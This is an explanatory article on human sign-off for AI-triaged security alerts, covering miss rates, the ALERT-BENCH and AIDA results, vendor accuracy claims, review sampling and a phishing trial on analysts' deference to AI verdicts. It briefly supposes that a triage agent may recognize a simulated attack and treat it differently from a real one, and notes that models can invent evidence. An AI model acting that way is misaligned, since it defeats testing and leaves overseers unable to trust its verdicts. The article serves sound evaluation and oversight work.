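# Human sign-off on AI-triaged security alerts: workload and accountability

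## What AI alert triage does and what the analyst signs

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organization's systems for attacks and responds to them. Companies, governments and operators of critical infrastructure either run their own SOC or buy the service from a provider. When a detection rule or model flags activity as possibly hostile, it produces a record called an alert. Most alerts turn out to be harmless, but someone has to look at each one and make an initial decision, called triage, to close it or escalate it for further work.

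SOCs usually divide the work into tiers. Tier 1 triages the alerts, and tiers 2 and 3 investigate the escalated ones in more depth. If tier 1 mistakes harmless activity for an attack and escalates it, this takes up some of a colleague's time. Tier 1 can also mistake a real attack for harmless activity and close the alert. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a closed alert may get no further review.

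Many SOCs now use an AI triage agent for part of their tier 1 work. The agent gathers evidence on an alert and gives a verdict with reasons. Most current agents run on a large language model that can search the organization's logs. Where an analyst has to approve the verdict, the recorded approval is the sign-off, and it makes the analyst a party to the decision.

### One alert, from rule to signature

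Suppose an employee signs in from Lyon at 9:00, and at 9:40 the same account signs in from Warsaw, about 1,400 km away.

Elastic's *Microsoft Entra ID Impossible Travel Sign-in* (2026) is a published rule for this case. Every 30 minutes, it checks the last 90 minutes of successful logins to Entra ID, Microsoft's login service. It raises an alert when one user's logins are at least 500 km apart and imply travel at 800 km/h or more. The Lyon and Warsaw logins imply about 2,100 km/h, so they trigger an alert.

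The alert alone is weak evidence of an attack. An attacker may have stolen the employee's session through a phishing page, but the employee may also be using a VPN, which routes traffic through a distant server, or a phone network whose traffic surfaces in another country. Tsegai and colleagues call innocent alerts like these benign triggers, meaning that the rule matched correctly but the activity was legitimate, which only local context can establish. Some detections try to remove these cases in advance. Microsoft's "atypical travel" detection ignores obvious VPNs and places where colleagues regularly log in. It has an initial learning period of 14 days or 10 logins for each new user.

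Elastic's rule comes with an investigation guide that gives a fair picture of the manual work. The analyst pulls all the user's logins in the time window and compares the browser and operating system at each location. The analyst then checks the network behind each address, since a rented server is much more suspicious than a home internet provider. Next, the analyst checks which applications the distant session opened and searches the audit logs for a newly registered login method, since attackers often add one to keep their access. Finally, the analyst asks the employee about the logins.

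An AI agent does much of the same work with automated searches. The agent described in Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* waits five minutes by default so that late events can arrive, then assesses the alert's own details. If it classifies the alert as low risk at that point, it stops. Otherwise, it looks up addresses and files in threat intelligence databases, checks how often the organization has seen them before, and plans further searches based on the results. An investigation takes 60 seconds on average and 20 minutes at most. None of the built-in tools that Google Cloud lists lets the agent ask the employee.

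Suppose the agent finds that the Warsaw address belongs to the company's VPN, that the browser matches, and that nobody registered a new login method. It returns a verdict of false positive, a high confidence level and a paragraph of reasons. Google Cloud's *Triage and respond to cases* describes how an automated workflow, or playbook, can then pause and show the analyst a yes-no question about whether to escalate the case or close it. The analyst reads the summary and signs off by selecting an answer.

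In other settings, the analyst signs a longer document. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a 14-month study in a university SOC where an AI system drafted a report on each ticket and the analyst filed the closing report under their own name. Analysts sometimes accepted one part of a draft and rejected another. Across 108 tickets, they reused some or all of the AI's text on 98, but kept its verdict on only 72 and its recommended action on 74. On 26 tickets they deleted the AI's stated uncertainty before filing, so the verdict on record is firmer than the one the AI gave. The analysts were experienced and chose which tickets to bring to the tool, so the rates may be quite different for a tired night shift working through a compulsory queue.

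### What the analyst can see and what stays hidden

Commercial agents show much of their work. In Defender, Microsoft gives the analyst the verdict, the main evidence, a graph of the decision steps and a log of the agent's activity. The university system went further and kept every query and raw response, but analysts barely used it until the researchers attached screenshots of the pages behind each lookup. There were three tickets in the first four weeks and 105 in the following two months. Banstola and colleagues attribute the change to the source of the evidence. An analyst still has to check a model's statement that a reputation service flagged an address, because the model can invent it. The screenshot comes from the lookup tool and shows the service's own page.

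Some agents add a confidence score or level, which is the agent's rating of its own verdict. An analyst can infer little about the error rate from it until someone has compared past scores with what the alerts turned out to be.

Missing searches are harder to notice than the evidence an agent found, because the activity log lists only the searches it ran. In the Lyon and Warsaw case, an agent that skipped the audit logs could write as reassuring a summary as an agent that searched them and found nothing. The analyst would notice the omission only if they already knew which searches the case needed.

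Missing logs cause a related problem. If the company doesn't collect a log, or the records arrive late, a search returns nothing, just as it would for an innocent account. Tsegai and colleagues found that agents often treated an empty result as support for closing the alert. When searches for surrounding activity came back empty, four of the five designs they studied closed at least 88% of the attack alerts.

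The model may also receive only part of the evidence. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) evaluates a system that gives the model at most 25 events per alert and the first 400 characters of each event's payload, though an alert can have more evidence than that. An analyst who reads only the model's summary also misses the omitted evidence, without knowing what was omitted.

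An analyst who signs a verdict also adopts the model's weighing of the evidence. The written reasons are model output too, and they can list the right facts without making clear which fact decided the verdict or how close the call was. On seven of the university tickets, the AI's draft called the activity malicious and the analyst closed it as benign. One was a clear AI error, in which the alert cited a malware sample as background reading and the draft treated it as if it had been found on the computer. Five of the others depended on how much an internet address's clean reputation should count against a rule that had flagged the traffic as malicious, which reasonable people can disagree about.

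The analyst also has information that the AI lacks, and the most important piece is often the base rate, the share of alerts that come from real attacks. The AI marked 40 of the university tickets as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 came from one rule about a tunneling service. Each looked odd in isolation, but the analysts knew that students on that network routinely set up such tunnels. The AI had no tool that could look this up.

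### Four arrangements

SOCs differ most in which verdicts need a signature at all.

Under **approval of every verdict**, the AI proposes each closure or escalation and a person signs it. The university SOC worked this way on the tickets that analysts ran through the AI. Its system could only read data, so a bad investigation could waste time but not change anything.

Under **resolve-benign**, the AI closes alerts it classifies as harmless and leaves the rest for people. For the alert types it supports, Microsoft's agent resolves those it classifies as false positives and leaves true positives open for an analyst. It records its reasons in both cases, and an analyst can reverse the classification, but alerts are resolved without human sign-off and nobody has to open them afterward.

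**Approval only for chosen classes** lies between these. Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation* gives an example that sorts alerts by confidence. A high-confidence false positive closes automatically, a low- or medium-confidence one goes to an analyst, and a true positive goes on to containment, an action that limits the attack, such as isolating a computer or locking an account. Customers can add a manual approval step before containment. A team can also choose by category, and VentureBeat recommends naming in advance the kinds of alert that need human review whatever the confidence score. If confidence alone decides, a real attack that the model confidently labels a false positive is closed without a person seeing it. A category rule prevents this for the kinds of alert it covers.

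With **later audit by sample**, the AI acts alone and a person later checks some of its work. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes keeping an audit log of the items that the operator never saw and requiring review of a sample of them. An audit can measure how well the AI performs, but an attacker may have been inside the network for days before the audit finds a wrongly closed alert.

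Real SOCs can mix these, for instance by letting the AI resolve benign alerts, auditing a sample of them, and still requiring a signature for any alert involving an administrator's account.

### How common AI triage is in late 2026

The best recent figures come from two surveys by the SANS Institute, a security training and research organization. Neither survey reports separate figures for AI triage with human sign-off, so they provide only loose bounds on the answer.

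*2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports on a survey of 444 people who work in monitoring or security operations. Of these, 79% use AI or machine learning tools, 36% as part of a defined SOC workflow and 43% outside one. The 79% includes any analyst who pastes log lines into a chatbot, so the 36% is a better measure of formal AI triage, though it also includes uses other than triage.

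The second survey covers AI across cybersecurity. Bromiley (2026), in *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, found that active use rose from 50% in 2025 to 78% in 2026. All 536 respondents came from organizations that use AI or plan to, so the 78% figure probably overstates use across the field. Bromiley also works for Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs. The most common use was incident investigation, at 47%. Only 27% of respondents called their deployment mature, and only 7% called it fully autonomous, with very little oversight.

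Trust lagged behind use. Only 37% of respondents were confident in AI triage decisions made without human interaction, and 63% reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats. About two-thirds said an AI security tool had led their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year. To check their AI, 52% review it periodically and 41% run it in parallel with traditional systems, but only 25% track recall, the share of real threats that the AI caught. Tracking recall would reveal when the AI wrongly closes alerts.

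Vendor surveys, which may be less reliable, give similar adoption levels. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports that 39% of respondents to a survey by Dropzone AI, which sells AI investigation tools, had AI in full production in the SOC. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports that 40% of the 250 security leaders and practitioners surveyed by Prophet Security were running AI in their SOC, and another 56% were evaluating or piloting it. Given these figures and Crowley's 36%, a reasonable guess is that somewhat more than a third of SOCs have AI built into their regular work.

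In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners between January 2025 and April 2026. Most valued language models for repetitive work such as reporting, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detection and incident analysis.

### The running example

The worked examples use one invented security team at a large company. All of its figures are assumptions. The team receives 3,000 alerts a day, of which 6 come from attacks, a base rate of 0.2% or 1 in 500. Its AI triage agent escalates 300 alerts and closes 2,700. It misses 5% of the attack alerts. The rest is arithmetic:

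| Assumed alerts per day | From attacks | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI escalates | 5.7 | 294.3 (wrong escalations) | 300 |
| AI closes | 0.3 (wrong closures) | 2,699.7 | 2,700 |
| Total | 6 | 2,994 | 3,000 |

The example's alert volume is realistic for a large organization. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, puts the enterprise load at more than 3,000 alerts a day, while the median organization in Prophet Security's survey gets roughly 100. The 5% miss rate is fairly optimistic, since Tsegai and colleagues measured rates from 3.1% to 70.2% across six agent designs. The example also assumes that the agent has enough capacity for all the alerts. Google Cloud's typical quota is around 10 investigations an hour per customer, or 240 a day, and alerts beyond that need manual triage.

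The AI wrongly closes 0.3 real attack alerts a day, or roughly 110 a year. It closes 2,700 alerts a day in total, so 1 closure in 9,000 is wrong. Attack alerts are 18 times rarer among closed alerts than in the incoming stream. They are much more common among escalated alerts, at about 1 in 53, though 98% of escalated alerts are still harmless.

The 110 wrongly closed alerts would probably mean fewer than 110 missed intrusions. One intrusion can set off several rules, and the team may still catch it through an alert that the AI escalated.

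## Measuring how often the AI closes a real attack

When the AI escalates a harmless alert, an analyst opens it and sees the mistake. A wrong closure, where the AI marks a real attack as harmless, is much harder to notice because nobody has a reason to reopen the alert. The team learns of the error only if someone searches for it or the attacker later does something more visible. In the survey that Kohgadai reports, 60% of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved to matter, with customer data, systems or the business put at risk. Respondents could report only the cases they eventually heard about, and a count of known wrong closures is a minimum for the same reason.

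### Miss rate, wrong closures and accuracy

The miss rate is the share of attack alerts that the AI closes. In the running example it is 5%, since the AI closes 0.3 of the 6 attack alerts that arrive each day. A team can also measure the share of the AI's closures that are wrong, which is 1 in 9,000 in the example. That share depends heavily on the base rate of attacks. If half as many attacks arrived, it would fall by about half, even though the AI would be no better at recognizing them.

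Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor measure of missed attacks. An agent that closed all 3,000 alerts without reading them would be right 99.8% of the time. The agent in the example catches 95% of attack alerts but is only about 90% accurate, because it wrongly escalates 294 alerts a day.

### The ALERT-BENCH test

Researchers can measure a miss rate directly only if they already know what caused each alert. ALERT-BENCH, a test that Tsegai and colleagues published in October 2026, uses recorded logs from a test network where other researchers had staged an attack and labeled the events belonging to it. Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of these logs through Wazuh, an open-source system for collecting and searching security records. They sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which came from the attack. The agent received one alert at a time, could search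 the surrounding logs, and then closed or escalated the alert.

They compared five common ways of organizing an agent, all running on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025:

| Design | How the agent works | Share of attack alerts closed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then gives a verdict | 40.4% |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticizes and revises its own verdict | about 51% |
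| ReAct | Makes up to five searches, choosing each after seeing the last result | about 52% |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three separate ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict | 54.2% |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions | 70.2% |

The simplest design missed the fewest attacks. Chain-of-Verification missed the most, although it processed more than six times as much text per alert as Direct-Prompt.

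I would not apply these percentages to a SOC in late 2026, since GPT-4.1 was already 18 months old when the study came out. The attacks also cover an unusually narrow range. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from web reconnaissance, the stage where an attacker is still looking for a way in. Guessing web addresses to find hidden pages produced 126 of these, and scanning a WordPress site for weaknesses produced the other 94. Another three alerts came from scans for network services, and two from an attacker gaining higher privileges on a computer. We can learn almost nothing from this test about how the AI handles stolen accounts or data theft. Many of the 220 alerts also came from the same sweeps of the same site, so they amount to far fewer than 220 independent trials.

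### Why the agents closed real attacks

The investigation records are more useful than the overall scores, because they show habits that a team can look for in its own agent.

One is the tendency to treat an empty search as evidence of safety. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned any records, but only 30.3% when at least one did. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%. A search may come back empty because logs are missing, but also because the agent picked the wrong time window or searched for something that occurs only once in the logs.

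The agent closes nearly every attack alert on which its searches return no records, but this can look reasonable to a team that checks only how often the agent is right. Across the five designs, investigations that returned no records led to 937 correct closures and 211 wrong ones, so closing was right 82% of the time. If a smaller share of alerts were real attacks, that percentage would be higher, even though the agent would still close nearly every attack alert on which its searches found nothing.

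Self-review also broke more correct verdicts than it fixed wrong ones. Self-Refine fixed 16 and broke 79, while Chain-of-Verification fixed 25 and broke 132. The two designs mostly erred in opposite directions. Self-Refine escalated more harmless alerts, with wrong escalations rising from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification reversed many correct escalations, cutting the attack alerts it caught from 121 to 67. Self-Refine retrieved no new record in 74 of its 95 reversals, so it mostly changed verdicts after rereading the same evidence. An analyst should therefore give little weight to a summary's statement that the agent double-checked its verdict.

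The agents did not investigate more thoroughly before closing an alert than before escalating it, although closing is the riskier decision. The number of searches differed by at most 25% between the two decisions, and four of the five designs ran fewer searches that returned records before closing than before escalating. ReAct averaged 0.92 such searches before closing and 1.24 before escalating.

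### How AIDA missed fewer attacks

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which splits the work among four components. A Strategist decides what evidence it needs, and an Executor, ordinary software without a language model, runs the searches and records whether each one succeeded, came back empty or failed. After at most five searches, the Strategist must give a verdict and cite its evidence. An Adversary sees the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's private reasoning, and looks for contradictions or missing information. A Judge then decides or orders another round, up to a limit of three. The Judge can close an alert only if there is positive evidence of a harmless explanation or the investigation was complete enough to justify closing it.

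On the same 1,247 alerts and with the same model, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other designs. Attacks made up 18.0% of the sample, so even a perfect agent would have sent analysts nearly as many alerts. Only about 12 of the 230 alerts AIDA escalated were harmless. An investigation took 12.7 seconds and cost about $0.11, which would be roughly $330 a day for the running example's 3,000 alerts.

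The debate between agents probably contributed little to the lower miss rate. In a smaller experiment with 300 alerts, the Strategist alone caught 92.6% of the attack alerts, the same share as the full system. Adding the Adversary and Judge cut wrong escalations from five to one, a difference that could be due to chance, and the full system processed more than five times as much text. In the main experiment, the Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly closing an alert that the Strategist wanted to escalate, so its reversals caught no additional attacks.

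The improvement more likely comes from the Strategist's instructions and the way it receives evidence. The instructions tell it to treat closing an alert as the higher-stakes decision and to try other searches when the first ones return little. They also warn that in a scan the alert itself may be the only sign of an attack. A team could add similar instructions to its own agent with fairly little work. However, Tsegai and colleagues tuned them on 170 other alerts from the same four-day recording, which was full of scans, so the 3.1% may make AIDA look somewhat better than it is.

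AIDA did much worse on the few attack alerts that were not web reconnaissance. It missed all three service scans and one of the two privilege escalations. Five alerts are far too few for a reliable rate, but I would want to see this tested before trusting AIDA with attacks past the reconnaissance stage. In a second recording, with a wider range of attacks, it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts. One miss in 20 is compatible with a true miss rate from about 1% to 24%.

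The miss rate also depends heavily on the underlying model. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, AIDA caught only 9.3% of the attack alerts in the 300-alert sample. With Gemma4 31B it caught all of them, but more than a third of its escalations were harmless. A team should therefore measure the miss rate again after changing the model or its instructions.

In a second benchmark, *SIR-Bench* (2026), a different agent missed 14 of 475 true positives (2.9%) and wrongly escalated 85 of 319 false positives. Its miss rate varied widely by category, at 0.7% for brute-force cases and 6.0% for misconfiguration cases. At the same overall rates, the agent in the running example would miss about 0.17 attack alerts a day and send analysts almost 800 harmless ones.

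### Error rates in live use

Benchmarks contain far more attacks than a real alert stream does. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the research, calls for benchmarks that better represent production conditions. Measurements from working SOCs avoid this problem, but often no one knows whether a given alert was a real attack.

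The most informative figure from live use comes from Sophos, a security company that monitors other organizations' networks. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system that processed about 3.1 million alerts over six months and closed 61% of them before analysts saw them. Its miss rate was 1.36%, or less than one wrongly closed alert per customer per week. In all but two cases, the same incident also produced other alerts that the system handled correctly.

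Turcotte and colleagues measured the rate by having people review a sample of the alerts that the system would have closed. Many teams could copy this method. It keeps producing new measurements as attacks change, and it gives the system new human decisions to learn from so that it does not train on its own closures.

The 1.36% still isn't a good estimate for an LLM agent. AACT is a conventional classifier that predicts what analysts will do with an alert from what they did with similar ones. A "miss" here means closing an alert that an analyst would have added to an investigation, so a real attack that the analyst would also have dismissed doesn't count. Both incidents that the system missed entirely were traced to alerts that analysts had mislabeled. The task was also easier in one respect, since analysts investigated about 13% of the alerts in the Sophos dataset, compared with the 0.2%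 that come from attacks in the running example.

Figures for LLM agents in live use usually measure agreement with analysts. Elastic reports that in its own SOC the share of correct AI verdicts rose from 60% to 92% after it gave its agents more context, including the reasons analysts gave for closing past cases on the same rule. "Correct" means that the verdict matched the closing reason an analyst chose. The analysts could see the AI's verdict first, and one click on "Close Case: AI Correct" fills in the notes and closes the case. Some of the improvement is surely real, because analysts had previously ignored the summaries as unreliable. But the measure would also rise if analysts became more willing to click the button.

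Google Cloud uses a similar measure, "verdict alignment", which compares its agent's verdict with that of a human expert investigating the same alert. An expert who investigates independently provides a much better check than one who approves the AI's answer. But agreement across all alerts mostly reflects agreement on harmless ones, and if the expert makes the same mistake as the agent, it counts as a success.

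Anthropic (2026) is more open about what it has not yet measured. Its in-house triage tool cut the share of alerts that turned out to be false positives from about a third to 7%. The company says accuracy is harder to quantify than speed. Its team tracks disagreements with the tool's verdicts but is still building the feedback needed to learn how often the tool or the analysts miss something the other would catch.

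### What vendors' accuracy figures leave open

Vendors publish higher numbers, usually without enough detail to work out a miss rate. For example, Intezer's AI triage product investigated more than 25 million alerts, escalated fewer than 2% of them and reached 98% verdict accuracy, according to The Hacker News. Schonberg (2026), in *Alert fatigue is costing you*, describes the same data for Intezer and claims that investigating every alert brings missed threats "near zero", but does not explain how the company judged whether verdicts were right.

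An agent with those two figures could miss every attack in the running example. Of the 3,000 alerts, it could escalate 54 harmless ones and close the rest, including all 6 that came from attacks. With those 60 errors, it would be exactly 98% accurate and would escalate only 1.8% of alerts. I have no reason to think that Intezer's product performs like this, but the published figures don't rule it out.

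According to the same account, an average organization has 450,000 alerts a year, and 1% of them is roughly 54 real threats. But 1% of 450,000 is 4,500. Elsewhere in the account, the 1% refers to confirmed incidents that began as low-severity alerts, so the 54 may be 1% of a smaller number of incidents. Either way, the figure concerns alerts that nobody investigates under older arrangements, so it can't serve as an error rate for the AI.

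Rapid7 (2025) advertises a "99.93% benign alert closure rate" for its AI triage. This could mean that the system closes 99.93% of harmless alerts, which would not show how often it closes real attacks. It could also mean that 99.93% of the alerts it closes are harmless. That would be reassuring where attacks are common, but at the running example's base rate, the system would wrongly close about 1.9 alerts a day, nearly a third of all attack alerts.

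Other claims have similar gaps. Anthropic's *eSentire scales elite cybersecurity expertise with Claude in Amazon Bedrock* cites 95% accuracy "matching top SOC analysts" across 1,000 investigations for eSentire, a security provider that uses Claude. Google Cloud says its agent has investigated more than 5 million alerts, but that figure doesn't measure how often it was wrong. D3 Security's *100 Wrong Verdicts a Day* points out that at 10,000 alerts a day, even 99% accuracy means 100 wrong verdicts. D3 is also a vendor, but the arithmetic applies to any product. At the running example's base rate, only 20 of those 10,000 alerts would come from attacks, so between 0 and 20 of the 100 errors could be wrong closures.

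A buyer should ask how many alerts from confirmed attacks the vendor tested the AI on, how many of those the AI closed, and who determined the correct verdicts. In the survey Kohgadai reports, 19% of AI users said they rely on the vendor's accuracy figures to check verdicts, and 40% said they have senior analysts check a sample.

### How many closures a team has to review

A team can estimate how often the AI closes a real attack by picking closed alerts at random, investigating them properly and counting the errors. However, wrong closures are so rare that a small sample will usually contain none.

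Suppose a share *p* of closures is wrong. The chance that one randomly chosen closure is right is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them are all right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*. For small error rates the answer is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if a team reviews *n* closures and finds no errors, it can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/*n*:

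| Closures reviewed, no errors found | 95% upper bound on the share that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3%, or 1 in 33 |
| 300 | 1%, or 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 27,000 | about 0.011%, or 1 in 9,000 |

If the running example's team reviews 100 random closures a day and never makes a mistake, it has a 72% chance of finding no wrong closures among the 3,000 it reviews in 30 days. If it finds none, the bound is 1 in 1,000. Because the AI closes 2,700 alerts a day, this bound still allows 2.7 wrong closures a day. The AI correctly escalates 5.7 attack alerts a day, so that would be a miss rate of 32%. After a month with no wrong closures found, the team therefore can't tell whether the AI misses 5% of attack alerts or almost a third.

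At the true rate of 1 in 9,000, the team needs about 27,000 perfect reviews, or 270 days, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. Reviewers also make mistakes. If their catch rate, the share of the AI's wrong closures that they correct, is 54%, the team needs 27,000 / 0.54, or about 50,000 reviews, which takes 500 days. One error would still give only a very rough estimate of the rate. To expect ten errors, the team would need 90,000 perfect reviews.

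Random sampling is a slow way to find wrong closures, even when the AI closes every real attack. If the agent in the running example closed all 6 attack alerts a day along with its usual harmless ones, about 1 closure in 450 would be wrong. The team would have to review about 1,350 closures without error, roughly two weeks' work, for a 95% chance of finding a wrong closure.

### Getting more from each review

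A team can find an error much sooner by reviewing the closures most likely to be wrong. Suppose that closures involving administrator accounts and a few other sensitive categories make up 5% of the total but contain half of the wrong closures. That is 135 closures a day containing 0.15 errors, or 1 in 900. A 95% chance of finding an error then takes 2,700 reviews instead of 27,000, if reviewers never miss an error. At 100 reviews a day, that is 27 days instead of 270.

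The team should still spend some reviews on the remaining closures. Otherwise it will never learn whether it has judged risk correctly, and an attacker may well use a kind of activity that the team considers safe. To calculate an overall error rate, the team has to weight each category's rate by its share of all closures. If it pools the results instead, the extra reviews of risky alerts will make the AI look worse than it is.

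Turcotte and colleagues used a related method, sampling equally from each alert category. Their dataset had 4,002 categories, and 1,756 of them together made up 0.2% of the alerts. Some of these were badly formatted titles, but a simple random sample would have almost entirely missed any rare attack types among them.

ALERT-BENCH suggests two other signs that a closure may be wrong. About 18% of closures were wrong when no search had returned a record, roughly twice the rate for other closures. Disagreement between agents is probably even more useful. Direct-Prompt closed 91 attack alerts, and at least one of the other four designs escalated 65 of them. Someone who reviewed only the closures where another design disagreed would have found those 65 errors among at most 208 alerts. At the running example's much lower base rate, they would find perhaps 1 error in 1,800 reviews, which is still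 about five times better than random sampling. This requires running several agents on every alert.

Reviewing fewer alerts more deeply can also help, but not always. The benefit depends on the number of reviews multiplied by the catch rate. Suppose a team has time for 100 quick reviews or 25 thorough ones. If quick reviews catch 54% of wrong closures and thorough ones catch 90%, the quick reviews are worth 54 perfect ones and the thorough reviews only 22.5.

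But some wrong closures look right on the evidence the AI presents, because the decisive search is missing. If quick reviews catch only 5% of those, 100 quick reviews are equivalent to 5 perfect ones, and the 25 thorough reviews are much better. A thorough review means going back to the original logs, running the searches the AI skipped, and asking the employee or examining the computer where necessary. In Intezer data reported by The Hacker News, memory scans for 82,000 alerts found 2,600 active infections. In 51% of those, the security software had already marked the threat as mitigated, so rereading its report would not have revealed the infection. Intezer sells this kind of scan, so its numbers call for some caution.

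I'd therefore use quick reviews for categories where the AI's summary normally contains the facts needed to judge the closure, and reserve thorough reviews for closures where searches returned nothing, logs are missing or the account is unusually valuable.

### Simulated attacks

The most efficient way to estimate the miss rate is to run harmless versions of real attack techniques on the team's own network and see what the AI does with the resulting alerts. The team can do this itself or hire testers. Planted errors, which are known wrong verdicts that a team slips into the review queue, test the human reviewers instead of the AI.

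Every alert in such a test comes from a known attack, so the team doesn't have to search through thousands of harmless closures. If the AI misses 5% of attack alerts, about 60 independent simulated attacks give a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss. Random sampling needs 27,000 perfect reviews for the same chance. The 3/*n* rule also applies here, but it now gives an upper limit on the miss rate itself. If the AI escalates all 100 alerts from 100 independent simulations, its miss rate on attacks like those is probably below 3%. In the survey that Kohgadai reports, 32% of AI users test verdicts against labeled data or simulated attacks.

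Independence matters because one simulated scan can easily produce 60 similar alerts, and an agent that gets the first one wrong will probably get most of the others wrong too. ALERT-BENCH has this weakness in its web reconnaissance alerts. A better test uses many techniques, several kinds of account and different times of day, and includes quiet actions such as a login with a stolen password. If a simulated attack produces no alert, it reveals a gap in the team's detection rules but doesn't test the AI.

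D3 Security suggests a variation in which the tester makes a data source unavailable during an investigation and checks whether the agent still returns a confident verdict. The safe result is for the agent to hand the alert to a person and name the source it couldn't reach. This tests whether the agent treats a failed search as one that found nothing, and it takes only a few minutes in a product demonstration.

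Simulations are seriously limited because they cover only attacks that someone thought to simulate. Reviewing a random sample of closures is slow, but it has some chance of finding the others. The agent may also recognize a test from an account name or a well-known testing tool and treat it differently from a real attack. The risk is greater with agents that learn from past cases, as Elastic's do. If analysts close simulated attacks with the note "authorized test, harmless", the agent may start closing the real versions too, so the team should keep those notes out of the history that the agent reads.

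## Reviewing an alert the AI has closed

The 54% catch rate used in the calculations above comes from a randomized trial at Microsoft, the most direct evidence so far on how security analysts respond to an AI's verdict.

### The Microsoft phishing trial

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a Microsoft agent that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious. The participants were 167 professional security analysts from outside the company. Each judged 25 real emails as malicious or not malicious and could not go back to change an answer. They could open a folder for each email with screenshots, the message's code, its links and cleaned copies of any attachments.

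Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

- The control group (52 people) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The "Aware" group (56 people) saw the agent's verdict on each email and could open a file with its reasons. The emails that the agent called malicious came first.
- The "Blind" group (59 people) saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group, but no verdicts or reasons, and did not know that an AI had sorted them.

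The emails came from a set of 93, of which experts judged 11 malicious. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono had to create errors by reversing verdicts and borrowing the reasons from similar emails. For example, a phishing email that imitated Microsoft 365 received a "not malicious" verdict, with the reasons the agent had given for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. Each analyst's queue contained one wrong closure and one wrong escalation. The other 23 emails were 4 attacks and 19 harmless messages, all with correct verdicts.

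Bono told the Aware group that about 80% of malicious verdicts and 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were correct. These rates matched the group's queue exactly, since 19 of the 20 emails marked "not malicious" were harmless.

Pay depended on both speed and accuracy. Analysts earned four points for recognizing an attack and one point for recognizing a harmless email. Bono then combined each person's rank on accuracy with their rank on speed. The top tenth received $85, the next tenth $70, the tenth after that $55, and everyone else who made an honest effort $35.

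The table compares the Aware group with the control group, which judged the same kinds of email without seeing a verdict:

| Email | What the table counts | Aware | Control | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, AI verdict "not malicious" | Analyst called it harmless | 86% | 65% | 0.009 |
| Attack, AI verdict "not malicious" | Analyst missed the attack | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |
| Attack, AI verdict "malicious" | Analyst called it malicious | 88% | 82% | 0.367 |
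| Harmless, AI verdict "malicious" | Analyst called it malicious | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |

A wrong "not malicious" verdict made analysts much more likely to miss an attack. About 26 of the 56 Aware analysts missed it, compared with 9 of the 52 in the control group. Each person saw only one such email, so these estimates are fairly rough. The increase in misses could plausibly be between 12 and 46 percentage points, and the Aware group's 54% catch rate could be between about 41% and 67%.

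The verdict also helped with harmless emails. Control analysts called 35% of them malicious, compared with 14% for Aware analysts. The groups did not differ significantly on emails that the AI called malicious.

Reviewing every email with the AI's help took nearly as long as working without it. The Aware group averaged 50.5 seconds per email and the control group 56.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bono also reports separate times for malicious and harmless emails, but the breakdown mixes units, so it can't support conclusions about where the analysts spent their attention.

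### Did the analysts get worse at recognizing attacks?

Suppose an analyst feels some level of suspicion about every email. Attacks arouse more suspicion on average than harmless emails, but the two groups overlap. The analyst calls an email malicious if their suspicion exceeds a threshold. They can start to miss more attacks either because they have become worse at telling attacks from harmless emails or because they have raised the threshold.

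Signal detection theory is a standard way to separate these explanations. It uses the share of attacks that people call malicious (*H*) and the share of harmless emails that they call malicious (*F*). The function *z* converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then:

- Sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- Threshold: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

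A higher *d′* means the analyst is better at telling the two kinds of email apart. A negative *c* means the analyst tends to call emails malicious, and a positive *c* means the analyst tends to call them harmless.

For emails that the AI marked "not malicious", the pooled rates give:

| Group | *H* | *F* | Sensitivity *d′* | Threshold *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 83% | 35% | 0.95 + 0.39 = 1.34 | −½ (0.95 − 0.39) = −0.28 |
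| Aware | 54% | 14% | 0.10 + 1.08 = 1.18 | −½ (0.10 − 1.08) = 0.49 |

Analysts who saw the verdict could tell phishing from ordinary mail about as well as the control group (sensitivity barely changed), but they needed to be more suspicious before they would contradict the AI (the threshold rose by 0.77).

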